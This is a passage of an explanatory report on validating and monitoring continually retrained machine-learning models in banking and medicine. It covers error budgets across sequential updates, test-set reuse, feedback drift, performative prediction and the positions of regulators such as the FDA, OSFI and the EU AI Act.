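The stricter policies took longer to approve good updates. When proposals were improving, every policy that allowed updates ended at a sensitivity of about 95 or 96 per cent, but average sensitivity over the whole period was almost ten points lower under the two strict policies than under the policy of approving everything. In a real hospital, that gap would mean more patients whose disease the software missed while a better version waited for approval.

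These were simulations with invented manufacturers, and the patients stayed the same except in the test of changing conditions. Feng and colleagues also concluded that their strict policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up many useful updates. They suggested that human experts might do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. This would suit the X-ray model well, since it would go through about eight versions between expert reviews.

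### Errors that accumulate over many tests

Bio-creep can happen even when every test gives the right answer. Tests also give wrong answers, and a longer series contains more of them. If each independent test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a harmful update, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful updates passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. This is the same calculation as for false alarms across 20 groups of customers. After 90 harmful updates, the chance is 99 per cent. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the general formula as 1 − (1 − η)^G for G harmful updates that each have a chance η of passing.

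The 64 per cent figure overstates the danger for most developers, because many of their updates will be harmless. A mistake also matters more the longer it lasts. The bank may replace a bad version of the fraud model the next night, but a bad X-ray model may stay in every hospital for three months.

Sun and colleagues address this by setting a limit on the chance of ever releasing a bad version and dividing that limit among all the tests. Update number r gets a share proportional to 1/r², so each share is smaller than the last. With a total limit of 5 per cent, the first test could have an error rate of about 3 per cent, the second 0.76 per cent and the tenth 0.03 per cent. The shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many updates follow.

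A stricter test needs more cases to detect a good update. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given improvement, a standard statistical test of the tenth update would need about three times as many cases as a test at the usual 5 per cent level. If the developer knew in advance that there would be only 20 updates, it could test each at 0.25 per cent, an equal share of the 5 per cent, and would need a little over twice as many cases for each.

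Sun and colleagues combine this budget with two other precautions. They freeze each proposed version before generating the data that will test it, so nobody can fit the version to the test. They also compare every version with the same standard analysis, which stops small differences from building up between successive versions.

They tested the method on two AI agents that make statistical decisions. One judges whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product, and the other decides whether a company should launch a new feature in its shopping app. A language model proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and they repeated the process 20 times. The agents were supposed to make false claims no more than 5 per cent of the time. Without validation, the false-claim rate reached 9.8 per cent in some versions of the drug agent and 18.3 per cent in some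 versions of the shopping agent. With the method, no released version exceeded 4.5 per cent. The agents kept 82 and 96 per cent respectively of the power, or ability to detect a real effect, that they would have had if someone had known exactly which updates were valid.

These agents were unusually easy to test because Sun and colleagues could simulate any number of studies whose correct answers they knew. The guarantee covers only the situations they simulated. Nobody can simulate next month's fraud as confidently, and a manufacturer would struggle to convince a regulator with artificial bedside X-rays alone.

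Fresh test data can be the hardest remedy to provide when it must come from real patients. The draft plan for the X-ray model requires 1,000 scans that show a collapsed lung. If the manufacturer updated the model four times a year and collected a new set each time, it would need 4,000 scans a year. At 30 cases a year per hospital, that would take every case from about 133 hospitals, and none of them could supply training data. The bank can get fresh test data much more easily because customers report new fraud every day.

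Developers can do less testing if they stop each test once its result is clear. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, developed a method for programs that propose several revisions of themselves at a time. It tests all the candidates on the same tasks in the same random order, reuses the current version's scores and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In six series of updates to a language model's prompt, it needed an average of 19.4 per cent of the possible scores to reach a decision, and none of its decisions was wrong. The method accounts for repeated checks of the results, whereas an engineer who stops an ordinary test when it looks good will approve far too many bad versions. Wang and colleagues also require the error limits for successive rounds to add up to no more than the overall limit, so developers who stop tests early still need an error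 budget.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) of JPMorgan Chase applies these methods to an AI agent that may change only a small adapter and the software around a frozen model. Each change must pass a statistical gate with a fixed error budget, and the gate produces a record that an auditor can check. Sengupta tested the agent on software repair tasks, which have clearer right answers than most banking decisions.

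### Why a test set wears out

A manufacturer that can't afford new test cases will be tempted to reuse the old ones, but its engineers learn something about those cases from every result. If they try fifty small changes and keep the ones that score well, some will have scored well only because they happened to suit the test cases. The next round of changes then builds on them. The score can rise while the model gets worse, even if the engineers never see a test case or intend to cheat.

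In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), who include several FDA staff, used simulations to measure how misleading reused test data can be. They started with the best possible model, so that every change would make it worse, and had a simulated developer test 50 changes on the same 100 cases. Each test had a nominal error rate of 10 per cent, with no correction for the number of tests. The developer got at least one inferior change approved in 75 per cent of the simulations. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. The simulated developer deliberately searched for changes that would exploit the test, and 100 cases is a small test set,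 so most real results should be less extreme.

One defence is to tell the developer only whether a version passed. The developer can still adapt to each result, but across every possible sequence of fifteen pass-or-fail results, it could submit at most 32,767 different versions. A crude correction divides the permitted chance of a wrong approval equally among all of them, which makes approval very difficult. Feng, Pennello and colleagues make it less difficult by passing the share from each successful test on to later ones and by accounting for the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and fifteen chances to update, the crude correction approved two updates on average, while their best method approved 5.5. That method requires the developer to state in advance exactly how it would normally retrain the model, and a manufacturer with an authorised change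 plan has already done much of this work.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the pass-or-fail approach to AI systems that revise themselves. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the same evaluation set was used throughout. Under other approval methods, up to 20.7 per cent of the approved changes were not real improvements. Under the paper's method, every approved change was a real improvement, and the final classifier was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

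Under their guarantee, each later update must be a larger improvement to be reliably detected, because the smallest improvement the test can detect grows with the number of rounds and earlier approvals. Suppose the test set has 10,000 cases, the overall error limit is 5 per cent, each round has one candidate, and the two versions being compared disagree on 5 per cent of cases. Their formula then gives a smallest detectable improvement of about 0.7 percentage points in the first round and about 2.2 points by round 100, after ten approvals.

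A single night's retraining would rarely improve the fraud model by that much, so a bank that required proof of improvement on an old test set would soon stop updating it. The bank would do better to require that each version is not materially worse than the best earlier one, and to keep replacing old test payments with newly confirmed fraud. The X-ray manufacturer's test cases stay relevant for longer but cost more to replace, so it has good reason to limit what its engineers learn from each test and to replace part of the set every year. A fresh test set will not help the bank or the manufacturer if its labels come from people who had already seen the model's answers.

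### Whether effective challenge can keep up

All these methods depend on somebody who is willing to fail a version. For banks, the Federal Reserve text mentions the possible conflict of interest between developers and validators, but says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure. The PRA is more demanding. It expects validators to report separately from developers, to have access to the board and to have no stake in whether a model is approved. The American position has some merit, because a separate department can still do superficial work. But a reviewer whose bonus depends on the same manager as the developer's will find it harder to be rigorous when a release is late.

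Reviewers at the FDA or a notified body are more independent than a bank's own reviewers, but they usually work from the manufacturer's results without testing the model themselves. They do not review later versions released under an authorised change plan, so for those versions both sectors rely mainly on people inside the organisation that wants the update.

The reviewers can't fully review every nightly version. If one review takes one person two weeks, 365 versions a year would occupy about 16 full-time reviewers for the fraud model alone, and a large bank may have hundreds of other models. Random sampling would not solve the problem. If seven of the year's versions were bad and the reviewers examined one a month, they would have only about a 21 per cent chance of picking any of the seven.

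Reviewers can keep pace if they concentrate on the automatic test. They can choose its cases, set its limits and try to build a bad version that passes. The monthly sample then helps check the test, because a fault that a person finds in an approved version may reveal a kind of failure the test doesn't measure. The PRA allows a similar division of work, in which developers or users may monitor a model's performance while validators judge whether that monitoring is adequate and periodically revalidate the model.

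Ghifiardi and Rachman show how to build such a separation into the software. In their design for updating the security tool, whoever proposes a change can see only development cases. An independent evaluator controls the test data, the grading and the test protocol, which nobody may alter once testing begins. A separate board decides on release, and no member may be the only reviewer of their own research. Storage permissions enforce these roles. Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet reported results from running the process.

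During a test of the existing tool, the program that ran the models automatically replaced two sets of weights partway through a comparison, so some results came from different files than the records showed. A reviewer of a model that changes every night should record the exact version behind each result, or the bank may approve one version and release another.

Effective challenge also requires reviewers to have enough authority to force a change. When a model is updated once a year, a reviewer can use that authority by refusing to approve the next version. Nobody approves the fraud model's nightly versions, however, and a critical report could take weeks to reach a committee while the bank keeps releasing new ones. Reviewers therefore need the power to stop the nightly retraining themselves and keep the last acceptable version in service until the developers have answered their objections.

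## How a model's outputs distort the feedback it learns from

A reviewer needs evidence before she stops the fraud model's nightly retraining, and much of it is the analysts' decisions that also train the model. The model's earlier outputs influence those decisions, so training on them can cause feedback drift.

### Telling feedback drift from other drift

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* gives an example of data drift in models that predict kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one hospital, alerts and overdiagnosis rose over the years although the three conditions stayed about as common, probably because patients' records came to contain more observations. Concept drift occurs, for example, when criminals start buying train tickets with stolen cards, because a ticket purchase is then more likely to be fraudulent.

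Feedback drift can happen even when the payments and the criminals stay the same. Suppose the fraud analysts come to trust the model and start clearing its lower-scored flags without reading them. Some frauds they would previously have caught now enter the training data as legitimate payments, and the next version learns to let similar ones through.

A useful test for feedback drift is whether the labels would have been the same if the bank had switched the model off. They would have been for the hospital records and the train tickets, but not for the analysts' decisions. The difference matters because the usual response to data drift or concept drift is to retrain on the newest data, which may be the most distorted under feedback drift.

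### When only flagged cases get a proper label

Suppose criminals make 100 fraudulent payments in a day. The model flags 60 of them, and the analysts confirm all 60. Nobody examines the other 40, and the bank's system records every unexamined payment as legitimate.

| | In the bank's records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 60 | 100 |
| Frauds the model flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 60% |

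The bank measures a perfect detection rate because its count of frauds excludes the ones it missed. That night, the next version trains on 40 frauds labelled as honest payments.

A better model would look less precise on these records. If the developers built a version that caught the same 60 frauds and 20 of the missing 40, the automatic test would count the extra 20 as false alarms and might reject the new version.

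The damage is greatest for the kinds of fraud that the model already handles badly. Say that 40 of the 100 frauds are gift-card purchases, and the model catches only 10 of those. If there were 400 gift-card purchases that day, 10 per cent were fraudulent, but only 2.5 per cent were recorded as fraud. A version trained on those records would rate gift cards about a quarter as risky as they are and would probably flag fewer of them. If it caught only four frauds among 400 gift-card purchases the next day, the recorded rate would fall to 1 per cent.

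Customers' complaints correct some of this distortion. If 25 of the 40 victims complain within three weeks and the bank corrects its records, the measured detection rate falls to 60 out of 85, or 71 per cent. That is closer to the true rate but still too high, and by then about twenty versions of the model have trained on the false labels. Frauds that customers never notice stay in the data labelled as honest payments.

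Lenders have a harder problem, because a loan that was never made has no outcome to record. If a bank rejects 300 of 1,000 applicants, it will not find out which of the 300 would have repaid. Unlike the fraud labels, which are false, these outcomes are missing, and a model trained without them can score applicants too high or too low. Suppose the bank accepts self-employed applicants only if they have large savings. Its records will show that self-employed borrowers repay well, so the next version may approve self-employed applicants who have no savings. If the bank instead scores one district too low and rejects almost everyone there, it never collects the repayments that would reveal the error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such loops, warns that some groups can shrink in successive rounds of training data and, in extreme cases, disappear.

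Policing has the same problem. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier mathematical model of a city that sends police wherever they have discovered the most crime. In the model, if one of two areas starts with slightly more crime, it eventually gets all the police, because officers can't discover crime where they never go.

The X-ray model is less exposed to this problem because a radiologist eventually reads the scans it does not flag. But the manufacturer benefits only if it collects the findings on those scans as well as the responses to the model's flags.

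### When people defer to the model

Labels can also be wrong when people examine every case, because automation bias can lead a clinician to accept a model's mistake. Such a mistake ordinarily affects one patient, but a manufacturer that uses the clinician's decision as a label also trains the next version on the mistake.

Suppose the X-ray model wrongly flags 100 healthy scans as showing collapsed lungs. Radiologists who hadn't seen the flags would diagnose collapsed lungs in five of them, but radiologists who have seen the flags do so in 20. The manufacturer then counts those 20 mistakes by the model as successes and trains on them.

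These errors do more harm than the same number of random errors because they all match the model's predictions. They are also harder to find. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested three methods of spotting wrong labels in public datasets. On income data, all three found random errors better than chance but were worse at finding errors the model had caused. On credit-risk data, none found the model's own errors better than chance.

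Doctors are also badly placed to notice that a model is wrong in general, because they see its alerts one patient at a time and each false alert can look like an isolated mistake. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

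*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a review of AI for detecting harmful reactions to medicines, gives immediate priority to recording whether clinicians accept or override alerts, because this "turns false alerts into training data". Overrides are probably safer to train on than acceptances, which could reflect either agreement with the model or deference to it. A doctor who overrides an alert may be wrong, but she has not simply followed the model.

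It is hard to tell from clinicians' responses alone how often they defer to a model. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTWatch, a model that has warned of deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians classed 36 as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They did not accept every alert, but the survey can't show in how many of the 30 agreements they would have reached the same judgment without the alert.

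To find out whether a prediction changed a doctor's opinion, a hospital would have to record her opinion before and after she sees the prediction. In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues recommend doing this for a random fraction of patients to avoid disrupting care. They warn that asking only afterwards is unreliable, because the prediction may already have biased the doctor.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

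Feedback can mislead even when everyone records the truth, because acting on a prediction can make it come true. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A hospital that wrongly expects a patient to die may give him comfort care instead of treatment, and his death then appears to confirm the prediction.

The opposite happens when people act to prevent what a model predicts. A hospital might arrange extra visits for a patient who seems likely to be readmitted, and the visits keep her out of the hospital. Her record then shows signs of high risk followed by a good outcome. A model trained on many such records learns to underestimate the risk those signs indicate. If the hospital relies on that model and stops arranging the visits, similar patients will again be at high risk of readmission.

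Successful treatment can make an accurate model look poor. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without extra help. The model issues alerts for 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and doctors prevent deterioration in 40 of the 80. The records then show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of them flagged, so measured sensitivity is 67 per cent instead of the true 80. The share of alerts that seem correct falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The fraud model, by contrast, looked better than it was, so no standard correction would work for both.

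Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true performance never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40 per cent and the share of correct alerts by about 65 per cent. They warn that a hospital could respond to this apparent decline by updating or abandoning a model that works. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* argues that when a risk score in medicine or credit already guides people's actions, replacing it with an updated one can leave the new probabilities wrong.

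The size of the problem depends on how much good the alerts do. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* gives preliminary results from a randomised trial in which CONCERN, an early warning system based on nurses' records, reduced deaths by 35.6 per cent. If that figure holds up, the hospitals' records used to train a later model would include many patients who looked likely to die but survived because of the warning.

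The X-ray model mostly avoids this problem, because nothing a doctor does after the image is taken can change whether the lung had collapsed at that moment. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, make the same point about diagnostic models in general, which infer a patient's present condition. They add that such a model can still distort the data that later models learn from. If the X-ray software gets patients treated sooner, a future model that predicts deaths from collapsed lungs will learn from patients whom the software helped to save.

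### A mathematical account of repeated retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that influence the outcomes they predict. In this theory, the data depend on the model, whereas standard machine learning assumes that they come from one fixed distribution. If a bank uses a model with parameters θ, its customers and analysts produce data with the distribution D(θ).

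Retraining then means finding the parameters with the lowest average loss, or penalty for wrong predictions, on data that the previous model produced:

θ(new) = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ(old))

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is "performatively optimal" if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss would be on the data that other model would produce.

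One of their examples, a biased coin whose odds depend on the prediction, can also describe a lender with two groups of borrowers. The numbers here are invented and much higher than real default rates. If the lender treats everyone alike, 70 per cent of the riskier group and 30 per cent of the safer group default. The lender trains a model on these results and charges the riskier group more interest. For every percentage point by which the model's predicted default rate for that group exceeds 50 per cent, the extra interest raises the actual default rate by 0.2 percentage points.

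| Version | Predicted defaults, riskier group | Actual defaults once the lender uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable version | 75% | 75% |

Each round closes four-fifths of the remaining gap between the lender's model and the stable version, so the two are very close after a few rounds. The final version predicts that 75 per cent will default, and 75 per cent do, so it would look perfectly calibrated when checked against outcomes. But five of every 75 defaults happened because of the interest rates that the model led the lender to charge.

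Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best ones, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Retraining therefore settles if the loss has these properties and people do not react too strongly to the model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

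If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts it will be busy and crowd onto it when the app predicts it will be quiet. If the app retrains each day on the previous day's traffic, it will alternate between the two predictions forever and be wrong every day. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss lacks the single bowl shape that γ requires. A network may still settle in practice, but the bank can't use this theorem to show that it will.

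*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, explains that even under the right conditions, retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit, so in practice developers stop when the updates become small. A bank could easily mistake small updates for a sign that the model is working well. Small updates show that the model fits the data it helped to produce, as the lender's model did.

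Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data react only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. When the data react more strongly, a stable model can be far from optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example, with ε between γ/2β and γ/β, in which retraining still converges, but to the model with the highest loss.

Even an optimal model may be bad for the people it affects. In the lending example, the optimal model would predict that 83 per cent of the riskier group default and would push the actual default rate to almost 77 per cent, higher than under the stable model. Its average loss is lower because defaults become easier to predict as the default rate moves further from 50 per cent. The loss function measures the lender's prediction errors and leaves out the harm to borrowers.

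In the fraud example, if the bank's records count as the data, a model that flags the same 60 frauds every day and labels everything else legitimate has a loss of zero. It is both stable and optimal by these definitions, even though it misses 40 frauds a day. The mathematics describes where retraining leads, but it assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but criminals change their methods and radiologists' trust in a model can grow over the years.

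### Simulations of retraining on hospital records

Adam and colleagues tested such a loop in 2020 on the records of 31,269 stays in a Boston hospital's intensive care unit, where about 10 per cent of the patients died. They built models to predict death and assumed that any patient wrongly predicted to die would receive comfort care and die. They changed these patients' recorded outcomes to death and retrained the model on the altered data.

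A simulation covering 1998 to 2019 compared three policies for updating a model. The model updated on unaltered records did best. The model trained on the earliest data and never updated did considerably worse, but it still beat the one updated on records altered by the model's own mistakes.

AUC, a common performance measure, did not reveal the problem. In one test, it stayed steady over 50 updates while the false positive rate kept rising. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If an examiner adds ten marks to every paper, more students pass but the ranking stays the same. Similarly, the model predicted death for more and more patients without changing their order.

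False positives rose fastest when the simulated doctors always followed the model, and more slowly when they followed it less often. In another test, the doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate increased, which helped with one type of model but not with another. Adam and colleagues assumed these levels of trust rather than measuring them in real doctors.

In the 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues studied how the retraining method affects the loop, again assuming that every false positive becomes a label. More flexible models did worse when errors were common. With an initial false positive rate of 20 per cent, a network with four hidden layers got worse much faster than a simple logistic regression, because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. At 10 per cent there was no clear difference.

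They also compared training on all past data with training only on a recent window. With all the data, including the original records from before the model's release, updating more often made no significant difference. With a moving window, frequent updates did much more damage once the original records had dropped out. Consistent with this, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier versions of a model converges for a wider class of problems than retraining on data from only the latest version.

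Fraud data go out of date quickly, so the fraud team has good reason to favour recent payments, but those are the payments whose labels depend most on the model.

Vaid and colleagues studied the opposite effect, in which a correct prediction leads doctors to save the patient. They divided the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems into ten periods, trained a model on one period and simulated its use in the next. They varied the share of correct warnings that prevented a death, starting at 5 per cent. They changed those patients' records from died to survived and retrained the model.

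For a model predicting deaths in intensive care, one retraining at the 5 per cent level lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the model set to find 90 per cent of deaths, specificity fell from 44 to 27 per cent, which would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who survive. Most of the decline came in the first two or three retrainings, and performance then roughly levelled off.

Those figures may overstate the effect of saving patients, because Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect 1 per cent of the patients the model correctly rated as low-risk, and that those patients would have the bad outcome. Some of the loss at the 5 per cent level may come from this assumption, although the researchers report that retraining can impair a model even when there is little or no neglect.

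They also found damage to models that had never been in use. In one simulation, using a model that predicts kidney injury prevented some injuries and so some later deaths. The researchers then trained a new model on those records to predict death. At the 5 per cent level, only 18 of 1,074 deaths in the training data changed to survivals, but the new model's specificity fell from 63 to 58 per cent. That is a large drop for 18 changed labels, and AUC barely moved, so part of it may reflect how easily specificity shifts when sensitivity is held at 90 per cent. The concern still applies to banks, which often run several models on the same customers. If a fraud model freezes a customer's account and she misses a loan payment, the bank's credit model may learn from the missed payment.

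According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023), specificity fell by 9 to 39 per cent after one retraining in the published version of the study. Such a wide range suggests a hospital can't simply apply someone else's estimate to its own model.

### Measurements from models in use

Colacci and colleagues based their simulations of retraining CHARTWatch on what they learned from its 100 alerts and from patients' charts at a real hospital. In the most realistic setting, they assumed that about 10 per cent of the alerts for patients who would otherwise have died led to their survival.

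In that setting, AUC changed by less than 2 per cent at each retraining. Vaid and colleagues had found a drop of more than 9 per cent at half that rate of prevention. The two groups studied different patients and made different assumptions, so their results do not directly conflict. The smaller estimate deserves more weight for a hospital ward like the one in Toronto, because it is based on what clinicians there did. But it still comes from a simulation of retraining, presented on a conference poster and based on 100 alerts at one hospital. The losses also added up over successive retrainings, so a model retrained every month could decline considerably within a year or two.

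Outside medicine, Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 retrospective analysis of the Zestimate, the house-price estimate that the property website Zillow publishes. The analysis found that the estimates amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices when the estimate was too high. A sale at an inflated price then looks like evidence that the estimate was right. For lending, Perdomo and colleagues and Adam and colleagues used real datasets but simulated borrowers' reactions or the spread of errors, so their results don't measure how much feedback drift a working bank has experienced.

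### When feedback improves a model

Retraining often works well. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell from 0.851 to 0.838. Over the same period, the error in daily bed forecasts roughly quadrupled for the unchanged model and shrank for the retrained one. Monthly retraining did not produce significantly larger forecast errors than weekly retraining.

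*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found a smaller gain from retraining over six years. A model that was never retrained averaged an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further improvement.

Both studies replayed past records, so the retrained models could not influence the outcomes they learned from. The hospital also knew whether each patient was admitted, whatever the model predicted. These are close to ideal conditions for learning from outcomes. If doctors began to admit patients because the model predicted admission, some of the benefit could disappear.

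Feedback can also reduce one kind of error while revealing little about another. Most of the payments that the fraud analysts examine will be legitimate, so careful decisions can teach the model to flag fewer legitimate payments. But those decisions reveal almost nothing about fraud that the model never flagged. False alarms could fall for months, a real improvement for customers, while the model missed more and more fraud.

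## Monitoring for feedback drift

A bank needs evidence beyond its analysts' decisions to notice that its model is missing more fraud while false alarms fall. Bank supervisors and medical device regulators all want someone to monitor models in use, but few address the possibility that a model has influenced the evidence used to judge it.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Under SR 26-2, a bank monitors its models as its clients, data and markets change. If a model's results keep falling outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it.

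The US agencies describe feedback only as a benefit. In the Federal Reserve text, user feedback "provides business insights that enhance future development", and managers who question surprising results can improve a model. This is good advice for conversations between a model's users and its developers, but much less suitable for analysts' clicks that go straight into training. The agencies never warn that a model can influence the feedback it receives, or that a bank might use that same feedback to judge the model.

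An examiner could still find some support in the text. The agencies suggest using real outcomes to evaluate expert judgement when a model's design relies heavily on it. The fraud model learns from analysts' judgements, so by the same reasoning the bank should compare those judgements with what customers later report. The agencies also mention risks that models share because they rely on the same data. If the analysts' decisions train both a fraud model and a credit model, a month of careless decisions could damage both.

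OSFI is more specific in Guideline E-23. It asks institutions to have processes for "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model resets its own parameters, and for the higher risk of drift in machine-learning models. Institutions should set thresholds, decide whom to notify when one is breached, and prepare contingency plans for a model that deteriorates or fails. They should also track changes in how people use a model.

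OSFI lists excessive overrides among the reasons to retire a model. Under feedback drift, too few overrides may be the warning sign, because analysts who have stopped questioning the model rarely overrule it. A bank should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in overrides as well as a rise. OSFI also wants institutions to document where their training data came from, although it does not mention contaminated feedback. With good records, a bank could tell which labels came from analysts who had seen the model's score.

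### What the FDA asks for

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. It recommends that manufacturers look for changes in performance and for possible causes, including different patients, corrupted data and changes in users' behaviour. A monitoring plan should also explain how the manufacturer will correct problems and tell users about them.

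The FDA generally would not require the manufacturer of the X-ray model to submit such a plan with a 510(k) unless the rules for that type of device called for one. It could require a plan as a condition of approval for a high-risk device, or when it classifies a new type of device. Other manufacturers can volunteer a plan to help show that they have controlled a risk.

In the part of the draft about testing before sale, the FDA asks manufacturers how they hide the device's output from the people who establish the correct answers, which is a good defence against contaminated labels. It does not repeat this recommendation for monitoring after sale, when radiologists normally see the model's flags. A manufacturer could therefore follow the monitoring recommendations closely and still judge its model by responses that the model had influenced.

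The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the draft on its lower-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it became a top priority for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft in October 2026.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) sought information on how monitoring works in practice. It noted that manufacturers evaluate many devices mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked what should trigger a closer look, how users' habits affect performance over time, and which methods work best for "incorporating clinical outcomes and user feedback into model updates". It did not ask how manufacturers check that the feedback is independent of the model. The request was not guidance, and comments closed in December 2025.

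In August 2026 the FDA published another discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which also sets no policy. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of outputs and watch for declining performance. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously been reluctant to make this exchange and may need new legal powers for the monitoring.

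It could be reasonable for the FDA to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward, if the monitoring used independent answers. Monitoring that relied on clinicians' ordinary reactions to the device might never reveal a decline in its performance.

### Why incident reports are not enough

Manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. These reports can expose a sudden fault, such as software that stops reading files from one brand of X-ray machine. They are much less likely to expose drift, which is a change in how often errors happen.

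If the X-ray model finds 90 per cent of collapsed lungs, its users expect some misses, so no single miss shows that the software has become worse. Suppose the hospitals see 1,000 collapsed lungs a month and the model's misses rise from 100 to 150. If staff report one miss in every hundred, the FDA will receive an average of 1.5 reports a month instead of one. The agency also won't know how many scans the model processed, so it cannot calculate an error rate from the reports.

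According to the FDA draft, users may also fail to notice a decline in performance if the process is highly automated, or if the staff who see a prediction do not later see the patient's outcome.

Surveillance can miss a model's poor performance or show a decline that isn't real. The Epic Sepsis Model was already in wide use when an independent evaluation found that its accuracy was poor, and a gradual decline would have been even harder to notice. In the simulation by Ansari and colleagues, the model only appeared to get worse, so better surveillance statistics of the same kind would not have helped.

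### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing feedback drift directly. The article, adopted in 2024 and reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must design these systems to prevent biased outputs from influencing their later inputs, or at least limit that risk "as far as possible". They must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain.

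The duty applies to the design of the system, so a provider cannot wait for a feedback loop to cause harm and then correct it. Before release, the provider would have to consider whether a radiologist who sees a flag can still supply an independent label. But Article 15 does not specify a test or how much the flag may influence the label. "As far as possible" could mean paying for blind second opinions, or only adding a warning to the screen.

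It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". The X-ray model stays locked between releases, so on a narrow reading the manufacturer is replacing one fixed system with another. On a broader reading, the product keeps learning because each version trains on responses to the previous one. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a pause between versions does not clean the labels.

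The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release. *Recital 155* describes this monitoring as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. A recital explains a law without creating duties, but this one supports reading Article 15 together with the monitoring duty.

These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 law that delayed them for medical devices also delayed them for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament. The Act makes an exception for fraud detection, so the bank could probably run its nightly loop without ever having to comply with Article 15.

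The Commission has a new power to limit duties that device law already covers, but it should find it hard to limit the duty on feedback loops this way, because the 2017 device regulation has no comparable rule.

### Why a dashboard can look healthy

Most monitoring dashboards compare a model's outputs with whatever labels the organisation has. If those labels also train the model, the comparison mainly shows whether the model has learned to match them.

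A fraud model might find 900 of 1,000 frauds a day in January but only 800 of 1,000 in June. If the bank's records include only the frauds that the model flagged and analysts confirmed, the dashboard shows a detection rate of 100 per cent in both months. Recorded fraud falls by 11 per cent, which a manager could easily mistake for success. The payments have not changed, so an alarm for data drift does not go off. The analysts may even agree with the model more often than before.

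The bank needs some information that the model did not influence, because adding more charts based on the same labels will not help. Getting that information always requires money, time or some exposure to harm.

### Reference sets and delayed outcomes

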